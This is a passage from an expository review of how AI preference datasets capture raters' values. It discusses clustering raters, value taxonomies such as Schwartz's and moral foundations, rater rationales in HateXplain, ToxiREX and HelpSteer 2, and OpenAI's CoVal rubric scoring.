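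The clusters reflected different things in different datasets. In OpinionQA, one consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the encoder had received no demographics. In DICES, one profile described people who tolerate offensive language and the other described people who react strongly to it. When the team allowed four clusters, every demographic group was spread almost evenly across them. The main difference between raters in DICES therefore resembles the personal severity in a multilevel model. It may not be a difference in values, since some raters may just use the scale differently.

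In DICES, two clusters predicted ratings better than the rater's country did. In the other two datasets with human raters, four clusters did better than religiosity or political ideology, the most useful single attributes. Demographic categories therefore miss important differences between raters. However, a developer needs some of a new rater's own ratings to assign that person to a cluster, but can ask for country or ideology before the person has rated anything.

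### Whether an inferred profile fits the person

A profile can predict ratings well and still give the wrong reasons for them. In the rent example, a profile that lists self-reliance and one that lists fairness between siblings will predict the same choices until a prompt comes up where the two values favor different choices. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder may pick arbitrarily among several possible explanations, and they leave asking people whether their profiles represent them to later work.

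One test checked whether the decoder uses profiles sensibly. Given two very different profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80 to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a question about refusing a vaccine, for instance, the profile that stressed individual liberty belonged with the prediction "moral". This shows that the predictions follow from the profile's wording, but not that the profile describes the rater accurately.

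In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked people about their values directly and also inferred those values from conversations rather than ratings. For about a month, 20 participants exchanged messages with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a curious friend and had no instructions to ask about values. Each participant also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values. A language model then read the conversations and answered the same questionnaire on each participant's behalf.

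Once the researchers combined the answers into value scores, the model's scores agreed moderately with the participants' own. The model tended to overestimate self-direction (valuing independent thought and action) and underestimate tradition. When participants compared charts of the two sets of scores without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire. If they had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked that chart only about 2% of the time. However, they may have partly recognised their earlier answers, which would favour the questionnaire even if it described them no better.

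Inference did better in another part of the study, where participants rated how much AI-written answers to value-laden questions sounded like them. On a scale from 0 to 100%, answers based on their conversations scored 77%, those based on their questionnaire 73%, and those meant to express the opposite of their views 35%. Conversations may have had an advantage because they also reveal how a person talks.

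The participants were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks, so these figures are a rough guide at best. One participant raised a more general problem, which is that someone who talks mostly about work gives an impression based only on that part of their life. The same must apply to ratings. A person's judgements of 50 rude comments contain little evidence about how much they value tradition in family life, so any claim about it in an encoder's output is a guess.

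Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, avoided this guesswork by starting from the questionnaire. They chose 152 contrasting profiles from a nationally representative American sample of 959 people and had Llama 3.1 8B give advice on dilemmas in which values conflict. Another language model scored the values each response expressed. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between those scores and the user's priorities, using only the values relevant to the dilemma.

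| Information or method | Rank correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| All 19 questionnaire scores | 0.292 |
| Values chosen for the dilemma | 0.372 |
| Values chosen for the dilemma, plus training on the chosen values | 0.522 |

To choose the values for a dilemma, they multiplied the user's score for each value, relative to that user's own average, by the value's relevance to the dilemma (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose a user scores 1.2 on security, 0.8 on benevolence and −0.5 on achievement, and the relevance of these values is 0.5, 1 and 1. The products are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.5, so the model would be prompted to emphasise benevolence and security and to give achievement less weight. Selecting values this way worked better than supplying the whole profile, just as a few similar comments predicted Reddit users'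 verdicts better than all their posts did.

Demographics brought the responses almost no closer to the user's values. This result concerns the values in a model's advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately did not measure whether the user would rate that advice highly. When 51 people judged a sample of responses, they noticed a much smaller effect than the correlations suggest. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the chosen values an average of 4.62 in targeted responses and 4.44 in ordinary ones. No human judges checked whether the method with the highest correlation expressed the intended values. All the methods worked least well for users who prioritise power and achievement, so even an accurate profile would serve some people less well than others.

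### Significant differences, weak predictions

Groups of raters can differ significantly even when predictions for individuals are weak. Averaging over hundreds of raters cancels out most personal quirks, so even a small difference between groups becomes visible, but those quirks still affect each person's ratings. This is why accounting for cultural zones could improve the fit in six of eight safety datasets yet reduce the variance between raters by only about 5%.

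In D3, average severity differs by 0.30 points between the African-Islamic zone and English-speaking countries, while individual severity has a standard deviation of 0.64. If severity is normally distributed with the same spread in both places, a randomly chosen rater from the stricter zone is more severe than one from the other about 63% of the time. Using zone alone to guess which of the two is more severe would therefore be wrong in more than a third of cases.

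When a developer aggregates ratings from a large pool, the pool's age make-up can decide the label even if age is nearly useless for predicting any one rater's answer. For the comment that 55% of younger and 45% of older raters call toxic, a majority of five younger raters will say "toxic" about 59% of the time. With 101 raters, a majority will say "toxic" about 84% of the time if the raters are all younger and about 16% of the time if they are all older.

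How well group membership predicts a person's answers also depends on the question. Political affiliation predicts answers in OpinionQA because the parties disagree on many of its questions. People seldom split by party over whether a joke is too crude or a chatbot's reply too blunt, and a few of a person's earlier judgements on similar material then predict their answers better than any demographic questionnaire.

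## Expert value taxonomies applied to the data

The studies described so far all needed information about the raters. For a dataset such as HH-RLHF, which doesn't link ratings to raters' backgrounds, researchers have little to study except the text. One option is a content audit, in which experts draw up a list of values and people use it to label a sample of the texts. A classifier trained on those labels then labels the rest, and the researchers treat the share of texts labeled with each value as a profile of the dataset.

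### Seven values from nine journals

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three datasets in this way. They say nobody had previously developed a method for auditing the values in RLHF data.

The team took its list of values from philosophy and ethics. They searched nine academic journals, including *Ethics* and *The Journal of Value Inquiry*, for "human value" and found 2,326 items after removing duplicates. They dropped 158 that they couldn't access, 425 that weren't research articles, and 1,623 that they judged didn't discuss values in a way relevant to AI. That left 120 articles. They labelled each article with the value it discussed most, then grouped similar values into seven categories.

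Five researchers at an American university, whose nationalities included Indian, American, Nigerian and Pakistani, then labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. Each text was a conversation ending in either the chosen or the rejected response, and the researchers gave it one label for its dominant value. After several rounds of practice and discussion, all five labelled the same 200 texts. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read in the same way as kappa. They had evidently learned to apply the list in the same way, but this doesn't show that the list suited the data.

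The team used 80% of the labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model, and tested it on the rest.

| Value | What it covers | Share of hand-labelled texts | Classifier's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | Information for immediate, practical use | 37.0% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | Knowledge for deeper understanding | 30.8% | 0.815 |
| Duty/Accountability | Obligations to society and at work | 9.5% | 0.813 |
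| Civility/Tolerance | Courtesy, restraint and cooperation | 7.6% | 0.808 |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | Compassion, kindness and generosity | 6.1% | 0.629 |
| Well-being/Peace | Health, happiness and security | 5.9% | 0.649 |
| Justice/Human and Animal Rights | Fairness, dignity and autonomy | 3.1% | 0.883 |

They then ran the classifier on all of HH-RLHF and on two other datasets. WebGPT Comparisons contains questions with pairs of answers from a model that OpenAI trained to search the web. Alpaca GPT-4-LLM contains instructions with answers that GPT-4 wrote.

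| Dataset | Wisdom/Knowledge | Information Seeking | Justice/Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4-LLM | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that all three datasets favour providing useful information and under-represent social and civic values. They find this particularly concerning for models that people may use in medicine or law enforcement.

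### What people asked and what raters chose

These shares mostly measure what people asked about. The team labelled a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel as Wisdom/Knowledge, and a question about where to get a flu vaccination as Information Seeking. Almost any reply to either question would have received the same label. The seven categories also cover all the hand-labelled texts, so the team had to assign a value even to purely factual exchanges. Wanting to know where to get vaccinated isn't a value under Schwartz's definition of values as standards for judging actions and people.

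The labels also don't record whether a response upholds or violates a value. In one conversation, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests calling women "Wombo" instead. HH-RLHF lists this as the chosen response. Obi and colleagues rightly describe it as unethical, but they still count the conversation under Civility/Tolerance. A response that violates a value can therefore add as much to that value's share as one that upholds it.

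Finding out what raters favoured requires comparing the chosen responses with the rejected ones. Obi and colleagues classified both sets in HH-RLHF, and no share in the table differs between them by more than 0.13 percentage points. This is weak evidence that raters were indifferent between values, because the chosen and rejected texts are identical up to the final response and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Software of this kind normally keeps the start of a text and cuts off the end, so in longer conversations the classifier may not have processed the final response at all.

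Opposite choices can also cancel out, leaving the totals equal. If raters preferred civility to duty in 500 pairs and duty to civility in another 500, neither value's share would change. Comparing the two labels within each pair would reveal such choices, but the published results contain only totals. For WebGPT Comparisons, the team classified the first answer in each pair, whether or not raters had preferred it. The Alpaca data they used had only one answer per instruction, so there was no choice to study.

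The classifier's errors are much larger than the gap between the chosen and rejected shares. In the team's random, hand-labelled sample of 6,501 texts, Information Seeking accounted for 37.0% and Justice/Rights for 3.1%. The classifier's estimates for the full dataset were about 31.8% and 1.8%. Sampling error for Information Seeking would rarely exceed 1.2 points, so most of the five-point gap must come from the classifier. It may be even less accurate on WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca, because the team trained it only on HH-RLHF conversations.

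The audit is more useful as a rough description of subject matter. About 3,000 of the 169,352 pairs in HH-RLHF (1.76%) concern justice or rights, so raters seldom had the chance to express a view on them. These pairs could still have a strong influence on the model, because a reward model can learn a lot from a few thousand consistent choices. Obi and colleagues accept that the imbalance may not harm performance. Their main worry, a reasonable one, is that so few examples can't cover the variety of situations in which justice matters.

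In the rent example, both answers respond to a request for practical advice. The audit would probably label both as Information Seeking, so its labels wouldn't show the difference between family duty and self-reliance.

### Schwartz's values as labels for text

A list designed to describe people's motives might capture that difference better. Schwartz's original theory contains ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle so that neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement.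 Letting the son stay for free might express benevolence, and charging him rent so that he learns independence might express self-direction.

Labels also need a direction, since a text can support or oppose a value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) combined several existing collections of texts labelled this way. In one collection, a sentence about a boy who wants to impress his parents in a baseball game counts as positive for achievement.

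Researchers often use language models to score how strongly a text expresses a value. Kim and colleagues tested how stable such scores are, using 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value and a scale from −10 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour). For 48% of the texts, the models' scores differed in sign. Rewording the prompt changed a score by 3.6 points on average.

The team then had the models compare texts and rank them by how strongly they expressed the value. They converted the rankings into scores with a formula that, for two texts, is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula behind most reward models. The average effect of rewording fell to 2.3 points, and agreement with human labels on the sign rose from 82.5% to 86.8%. The share of texts to which the models gave opposite signs also fell but was still 29%, so an audit that relies on one model could produce a different profile of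 the same dataset than an audit that relies on another.

### Moral foundations in hate speech

Moral foundations theory offers another ready-made list of values. Researchers commonly label texts with an older version of the theory than the one behind the questionnaire in D3. This older version has five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

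*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas et al., 2025) applied these labels to 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, most of them from existing hate speech datasets. Annotators with expertise in the theory gave each tweet up to three labels in order of prominence, or marked it as non-moral. For each label, they highlighted the shortest stretch of text that conveyed the moral sentiment. In one tweet, the writer complained that an allegation can now end a person's life and called liberals mentally ill. Annotators labeled it Cheating and Degradation.

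Two people annotated every Portuguese tweet. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.80 for four of the eleven categories and between 0.61 and 0.80 for the other seven. They reached these levels after discussing and clearing up misunderstandings, so the figures overstate their independent agreement. For the highlighted words, the team divided the number of words both people marked by the number either marked. This overlap was between 0.55 and 0.63, depending on whether the words supported the first, second or third label.

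The other languages had one annotator each, so nobody can tell whether a difference between, say, Italian and Persian tweets reflects the tweets or the annotators. The tweets' topics also affect comparisons between languages. Tweets labelled Loyalty or Betrayal contain about 30% of the words in the Portuguese collection and 11% in the English one, but most of the Portuguese tweets date from the resignation of President Bolsonaro's justice minister, an event likely to prompt talk of betrayal in any culture.

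Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, had two specialists label 7,000 Brazilian comments from political accounts on Instagram. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.811 for the most prominent moral foundation in a comment, 0.671 for the second and 0.612 for the third. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements more when the categories are further apart, but moral foundations have no natural order, so these figures are hard to compare with other studies. They still suggest that specialists can usually agree on a comment's main moral theme but agree less about what else it expresses.

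When Vargas and colleagues trained models on the highlighted words, they treated the first specialist's choices as correct, so one person's reading of Brazilian political morality became the standard for the models. Both specialists had reported their politics and moral values in a survey, but two people are too few to test whether those values influenced their labels.

General-purpose language models were poor substitutes for the specialists at identifying moral foundations. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B reached F1 scores of about 0.90 for recognising hate speech, but no more than 0.40 for naming the moral foundation. A smaller Portuguese model trained on the specialists' labels scored 0.77 on the foundations. Newer general models may do better, but a developer would still need expert labels to check them.

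A developer can learn from such labels that hateful comments in a dataset often use the language of betrayal, but not why a rater called a particular comment hateful. The rater may have objected to a slur and paid no attention to the betrayal.

### Choices explained in experts' terms

Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PALMs*, used expert theories to explain the choices themselves. They started from the choices in Community Alignment. For each one, a language model received the rater's demographics, the prompt, a response and the information that the rater had chosen or rejected it. The model then wrote a rationale in the terms of five families of psychological or cultural concepts:

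- personality, described by the "Big Five" traits, such as openness
- Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as individualism
- Schwartz's values
- moral foundations
- "primal world beliefs", such as whether the world is safe or dangerous

For each family, the model wrote four to six steps of reasoning. Dey and colleagues used these rationales to train a separate model for each of the five countries in Community Alignment. They then asked the models questions about personality, culture, values and morality, and compared the answers with data from people in those countries.

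Expert concepts evidently helped the models imitate a country's answers, though not in every area. On a scale from 0 to 1, the American model scored 0.726 overall, versus 0.699 for a version trained on rationales that didn't use the five families. The Italian model gained the most, from 0.610 to 0.703. But on moral questions, rationales without the five families worked slightly better in India, Brazil and France.

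The rationales may not be the raters' real reasons. The model wrote them after it was given each rater's choice, and Dey and colleagues describe them only as plausible explanations. The procedure also explains every choice in terms of values, even if the rater chose an answer because it was shorter. Yao's analysis showed that people in PRISM seldom gave their values as the reason for a preference. Because the model was also given each rater's age, ethnicity and politics, it may have filled the gaps with stereotypes.

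Researchers could test the model's rationales by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels to see whether it produces an equally convincing rationale for the opposite choice. They could also compare its rationales with the raters' own written explanations in Community Alignment.

### Taxonomies built from the data

Researchers can collect the values that appear in a set of texts and group them, instead of choosing a list in advance. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, did this with 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. Each dilemma had two options, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each option in one to four words. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, it named fulfilment and stability. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these values and both accepted 92% of them.

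GPT-4o produced 2,288 distinct values. The team converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped values with similar numbers and had GPT-4o name each group. They then grouped the groups in the same way, so the 2,288 values became 175, then 33 and finally 4. For example, "Perseverance in Love" became part of "Loyalty in Relationship", then "Commitment" and finally "Benevolence & Connection". The other top-level categories are "Exploration & Growth", "Security & Stability" and "Achievement & Impact".

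These four categories closely match the four ends of Schwartz's two axes. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their hierarchy, but the match is weaker evidence than it appears. The team decided beforehand to use four levels and four top categories. A formula then set the initial number of groups on the levels in between, and the team merged groups with identical or very similar names. Schwartz's theory is almost certainly in the training data of GPT-4o, which named the groups, and the team edited some of the names.

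Two researchers also sorted 458 of the original values into the four top categories by hand. They agreed on 423, and the automatic grouping matched 96.7% of those. This shows the categories are easy to tell apart, but the researchers had to put every value into one of the four, so they couldn't test whether a fifth was needed.

The hierarchy describes the dilemmas of Reddit users, and its contents vary by forum. The most common conflict was between stability and growth on the career forum and between security and connection on the friendship forum. The same method would probably give different categories for HH-RLHF, because in many of its conversations users ask for facts.

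Chen and colleagues also devised a measure that would suit preference data well. They had three language models choose between the two options in each dilemma and calculated how often one value beat another:

winning rate of i over j = (dilemmas in which the model chose i over j) / (all dilemmas with i on one side and j on the other)

All three models chose "Benevolence & Connection" least often when it conflicted with another value. The same calculation would work for human raters. Suppose one response expresses security and the other growth in 200 pairs, and raters choose growth in 130 of them. The winning rate of growth over security is 0.65, regardless of what the rest of the dataset contains. Unlike the shares in *Value Imprint*, this figure depends on what raters chose when the two values conflicted. The calculation still requires treating each response as expressing one main value,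 which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

### Guidelines and expert labels

Safety guidelines are also lists written by experts, although their authors seldom present them as theories of value. A guideline specifies which harms count, and trained raters apply it. Developers may then treat these raters' answers as "gold" labels, the correct answers against which they judge everyone else's.

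Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, examined the effect of changing the standard, using the DIVE dataset of prompts and generated images. DIVE contains scores from 0 to 4 by ordinary raters and yes-or-no judgements by trained raters who followed guidelines. The team first measured whether the trained raters were more likely to have called an image unsafe when a demographic group gave it a higher score.

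If the trained raters had flagged 20% of the images that a group scored 1, 40% of those it scored 2 and 60% of those it scored 3, each step up the group's scale would correspond to greater severity under the guidelines. If they had flagged 40%, 35% and 40%, a developer could not use the group's scores to judge that severity. A second measure was how well the group's scores separated flagged images from the rest.

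When the trained raters supplied the standard, Latino and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. When the researchers used the judgements of the other ordinary raters as the standard instead, Black groups did worst on both measures. The scores were the same in both comparisons, so which groups looked like poor judges of harm depended on whose judgement the researchers treated as correct.

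Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups well, while a mixed crowd's collective judgement did not. This fits the earlier finding that Black raters in DIVE agreed with one another more than with other raters, but the study did not test this explanation.

Mishra and colleagues propose improving data for guideline-based training by selecting, from every group, the raters whose scores best follow severity. If the guideline defines severity, this selects people who already share its authors' view of harm. The pool would still look demographically diverse. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups, but selection within groups could also remove the views that made a group's ratings different.

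### Comparability and coverage

Researchers can use a fixed list on many kinds of material, which is its main advantage. With Schwartz's list, they can measure a person's values with a questionnaire, identify the values in a response from its text, and check whether the two match, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did. This is harder with the Reddit hierarchy because no established questionnaire measures its 175 or 33 categories.

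Categories can differ even between versions of one theory. The hate speech collections have a single category for fairness, while the newer moral foundations questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Under the single category, a comment that the rich should share more and one that lazy people deserve less could both count as fairness, although raters who agree with one may reject the other.

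The criticism that a list can detect only the values it names applies to *Value Imprint*. The sub-values in its seven categories don't include tradition, loyalty or religious faith, so it couldn't have detected what Zhang and colleagues found, that models rarely offered answers reflecting traditional values. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their list is mainly Western and say that others can add values under its seven headings. But if someone added religious faith under Well-being/Peace, the seven categories' shares still wouldn't show whether it was absent from a dataset.

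Obi and colleagues accept that a different taxonomy could lead to a different reading of the same data. Schwartz's theory, for example, has no value called Information Seeking, so researchers who used it would have to classify more than a third of the hand-labelled texts differently. They might choose self-direction or leave many of the texts unlabelled.

Building categories from the data avoids some of these omissions, but it can't recover values that the texts don't express. If every candidate response to a bereaved user is secular, neither method will find religious values in them. Researchers who start from a fixed list can at least offer a "none of these" label, as Trager and colleagues did with their non-moral option, and then read the texts given that label to see which values the list is missing.

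## The reasons raters give

Some dataset makers ask raters for their reasons instead of inferring values from the text. The reasons take five main forms, shown here for a rater in the rent example who preferred answer B, the modest rent.

| Form | What the rater might give |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | The phrase "learns to support himself", marked in the answer |
| Structured answers | "Fairness", picked from a list of values and ranked first |
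| Free-text explanation | "B is better because his sister paid rent at his age" |
| Weighted criteria | "Suggest an amount he can afford": +8; "Tell the parent it's their duty to house him": −5 |
| General statement | "AI should give practical advice and not preach about family" |

A highlight shows which part of a text mattered to a rater, but not the standard the rater applied to it. Raters can also state a standard in general terms, though they may never have applied it to a real answer.

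### Identical words, different labels

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers, who also highlighted the words that justified their label. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used the highlights to study why raters disagreed. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had no "normal" label. All three raters found these posts harmful, but they disagreed about whether the posts were hateful or offensive.

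Such splits don't seem to come from careless reading, because raters who chose different labels often highlighted much the same words. The team measured the overlap between highlights in the same way as Trager and colleagues. If one rater marks four words and another marks three of those plus one more, they share three of the five marked words, so the overlap is 0.6. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of at least 0.5, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label.

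Different thresholds would explain this. Suppose two raters rate a phrase 6 out of 10 for severity, but one calls anything above 5 hateful and the other anything above 7. They will highlight the same phrase, but one will label the post hateful and the other offensive. The highlights don't show the raters' thresholds, so the highlights alone would suggest that the raters agree.

The raters may instead understand the word "hateful" differently, or one may have clicked the wrong label. In a short post with a single slur, almost anyone would highlight the slur. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three raters per post are too few to separate thresholds from noise, and HateXplain has no information about raters' backgrounds. However, 106 of its raters labelled at least 50 posts each in the training data, so a researcher could check whether the same people are consistently stricter. Consistent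 strictness would be better evidence for thresholds than the overlap in any one post.

The team also trained three versions of a small language model on these labels. The standard version, trained on majority labels, matched the majority on 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Training on the proportion of raters who chose each label didn't help, and a version with a separate output for each frequent rater did slightly worse on disputed posts (55%). Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, when people label the data. But these scores measure agreement with the majority, so learning a minority's threshold would not raise a model's score.

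### Structured answers about what a comment means

Raters can also disagree because they interpret a comment differently. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) uses a series of questions to record a rater's interpretation separately. Its dataset consists of Reddit threads in six languages, and three fluent speakers annotated each of the nearly 3,000 comments in the test set.

A rater first says whether the comment might be toxic and, if so, writes down its main toxic implication. The rater then answers set questions about whom the implication concerns, whether it is about their situation, nature or behaviour, whether it is negative, and whether it refers to the past, present or future. Software combines the answers into a sentence such as "Belgian police had negative behavior". Finally, the rater estimates how strongly the comment's writer believes or wants this.

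The annotators of the English comments, who were experts, went back over 47 comments and sorted their disagreements into five categories:

- **Error:** someone made a mistake.
- **Orthogonal:** the answers differ, but all are correct.
- **Conditional:** the disagreement only follows from an earlier one.
- **Subjective:** the annotators interpret the comment differently but accept each other's interpretations as valid.
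- **Disjunct:** none of the other categories fits, usually because one annotator rejects another's interpretation.

One comment discussed an earthquake in Turkey and the country's move away from secularism. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, while the others recorded bad behaviour by President Erdoğan or his government. This disagreement counted as orthogonal because the comment contained both ideas.

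All three annotators originally gave the same answer for 34 to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Agreement on the implication as a whole was much lower, rising from 4% to 43% after the same adjustments. About a fifth of the comments still involved a disjunct disagreement.

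The annotators classified their disagreements after seeing one another's answers, which may have made them generous. They also analysed only comments that all three had already agreed were toxic by implication. This leaves out disputes over whether a comment is toxic, where the annotators' values would probably matter most. Agreement on that question was only 0.35 on Fleiss' kappa among the English annotators. Schouten and colleagues have shown that some apparent disagreements are differences of interpretation, but not how often this explains a split between "toxic" and "not toxic".

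### From explanations to principles

Free-text explanations let raters give reasons that no one thought to include in a form. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer 2, a preference dataset with written explanations. A user types the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase it in English. The other, longer response says it doesn't understand the two odd words and asks for more context. The rater preferred the longer response and, in their explanation, called the short one "a little snarky" and dismissive. Without that explanation, their choice could suggest that they wanted more detail.

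Bell's team turned thousands of such remarks into a short list of principles. A language model rewrote each explanation as a general rule, and software grouped similar rules. The model then summarised the five most central rules in each group as one candidate principle. To score the candidates, a model judged which response in each comparison fitted the principle better, or whether the principle was irrelevant:

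score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

The 9 added to the denominator lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that correctly predicts all 3 of its relevant comparisons scores 3/12, or 0.25, while one that correctly predicts 60 out of 100 scores 60/109, or 0.55. A rule about paragraph structure could therefore outrank a rule about suicide that seldom applies but matters far more. Bell and colleagues recognise that explanations seldom mention rare dangers or principles that models already follow, so they took only half of their ten principles from HelpSteer 2 and the rest from general statements that PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave.

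In a survey of 51 people, 41 preferred this list to one produced by Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that infers principles from choices alone. This result doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because the new list also drew on PRISM. All 70 answers that gave safety, ethics or fairness as a reason favoured the new list, and these themes were much more common in PRISM than in HelpSteer 2. When another 50 people judged the principles one at a time, neither list's principles were significantly more popular.

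### How the question shapes the answer

Bell and colleagues counted how often keywords for six themes appeared in the two sources.

| Theme | HelpSteer 2 explanations | PRISM statements |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |

Raters may care about fairness even though their explanations rarely mention it. People explain a choice by pointing to a difference between the answers, so if both answers are fair, fairness can't explain why someone preferred one. PRISM participants, by contrast, wrote their statements before they talked to the models, so they could mention anything they hoped for or feared.

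The two sources also had different participants and instructions, and the keyword counts could miss a complaint about tone that used an unusual word such as "snarky". The 22-point gap for tone therefore can't be attributed to the question alone. Still, the kind of question very probably matters, because someone comparing two polite answers has little reason to mention politeness.

Even a general statement lists only some of what a person values. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 such statements from PRISM. They told a language model to look for evidence of each value in a statement before recording whether the person wanted it. The model had to give unmentioned values a zero, so a zero could mean that the person was indifferent to the value or took it for granted. Truthfulness, which 49% of people requested, was the only value requested by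 at least a quarter of them, and they meant different things by it. Bell's keywords for factual accuracy appeared in only 33.1% of PRISM statements, so the method of analysis also affects how common a value appears to be.

### CoVal's weighted criteria

Weighted criteria combine some advantages of explanations and general statements, because they concern a particular prompt but can also describe an answer that nobody has written yet. The largest experiment with such criteria grew out of OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared the public's views with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

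OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person saw up to 20 invented prompts where the right behaviour is open to dispute. Every prompt came with four answers, three of them written to express different opinions. Participants ranked the answers and explained their ranking. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add and rate their own.

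OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec to reduce these disagreements. In one of their two methods, they used participants' written explanations to check whether people supported the intention behind a change. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated participants' views as evidence but kept the authority to decide. It adopted some proposals and rejected or postponed others, but did not check the final wording with participants.

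In January 2026 the company released the criteria as a dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to inspect why a crowd prefers one answer to another. Language models first removed unusable entries, such as "I like this" or a request to be neutral while also taking a side, which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. Each prompt's rubric has two versions. The full rubric keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. The core rubric has at most four criteria, all compatible with each other.

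### One prompt, scored two ways

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The table shows four criteria from the full rubric, in shortened form. The ratings and numbers of raters are invented, but each rating has the same sign as in the dataset.

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks | 8 | 16 | 16 |
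| State a clear moral objection | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Keep a neutral tone, without scolding | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Tell the user to pay men more | −10 | 1 | −10 |

A criterion's contribution is its mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the warning contributes 8 × 2 = 16. A response's score is the sum of the contributions of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable sum. If that is the sum of all positive contributions, it is 30 here. A response that warns the manager and objects on moral grounds scores 24/30, or 0.80, and one that warns him in a neutral tone scores 22/30, or 0.73. A response can hardly object on moral grounds and keep a neutral tone, so scoring the full 30 points may be impossible.

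The fourth root gives 16 people only twice the weight of one. Participants never saw the criteria that others had added, so each added criterion had only one rater, the person who wrote it. If that person rates it +10, it contributes more than a criterion that 16 people rated 4 on average. An average can also hide disagreement. If eight people rate the moral objection +10 and eight rate it −2, the average is 4, the same as if all 16 had rated it 4. The full dataset includes the ratings, so researchers can look for such splits or try another formula.

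To make the core rubric, a language model rewrites every criterion so that its weight is positive, merges those that mean the same thing, and selects up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. People then review the result. A response's score is the share of these criteria that it satisfies. Under the core rubric for the manager's prompt, a response should warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage advertising for men only. The rubric omits the moral objection and the neutral tone, although both had positive average ratings. It therefore doesn't show that participants wanted conflicting things on this point.

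Putting criteria with negative averages into positive form can also reverse what a minority wanted. Another prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Suppose 12 people rate "take a clear side" −6 and four rate it +8. The average is (−72 + 32)/16 = −2.5, so the criterion becomes an instruction not to take a side, which is the opposite of what the four people wanted. In the real dataset, taking a one-sided stance had a negative average, and the core rubric requires thorough pros and cons. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubric often reflects the dominant views among participants.

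The dominant view may not suit the person asking. In a third prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. One of the four core criteria is that the answer should affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones, which a parent with traditional religious beliefs might not want.

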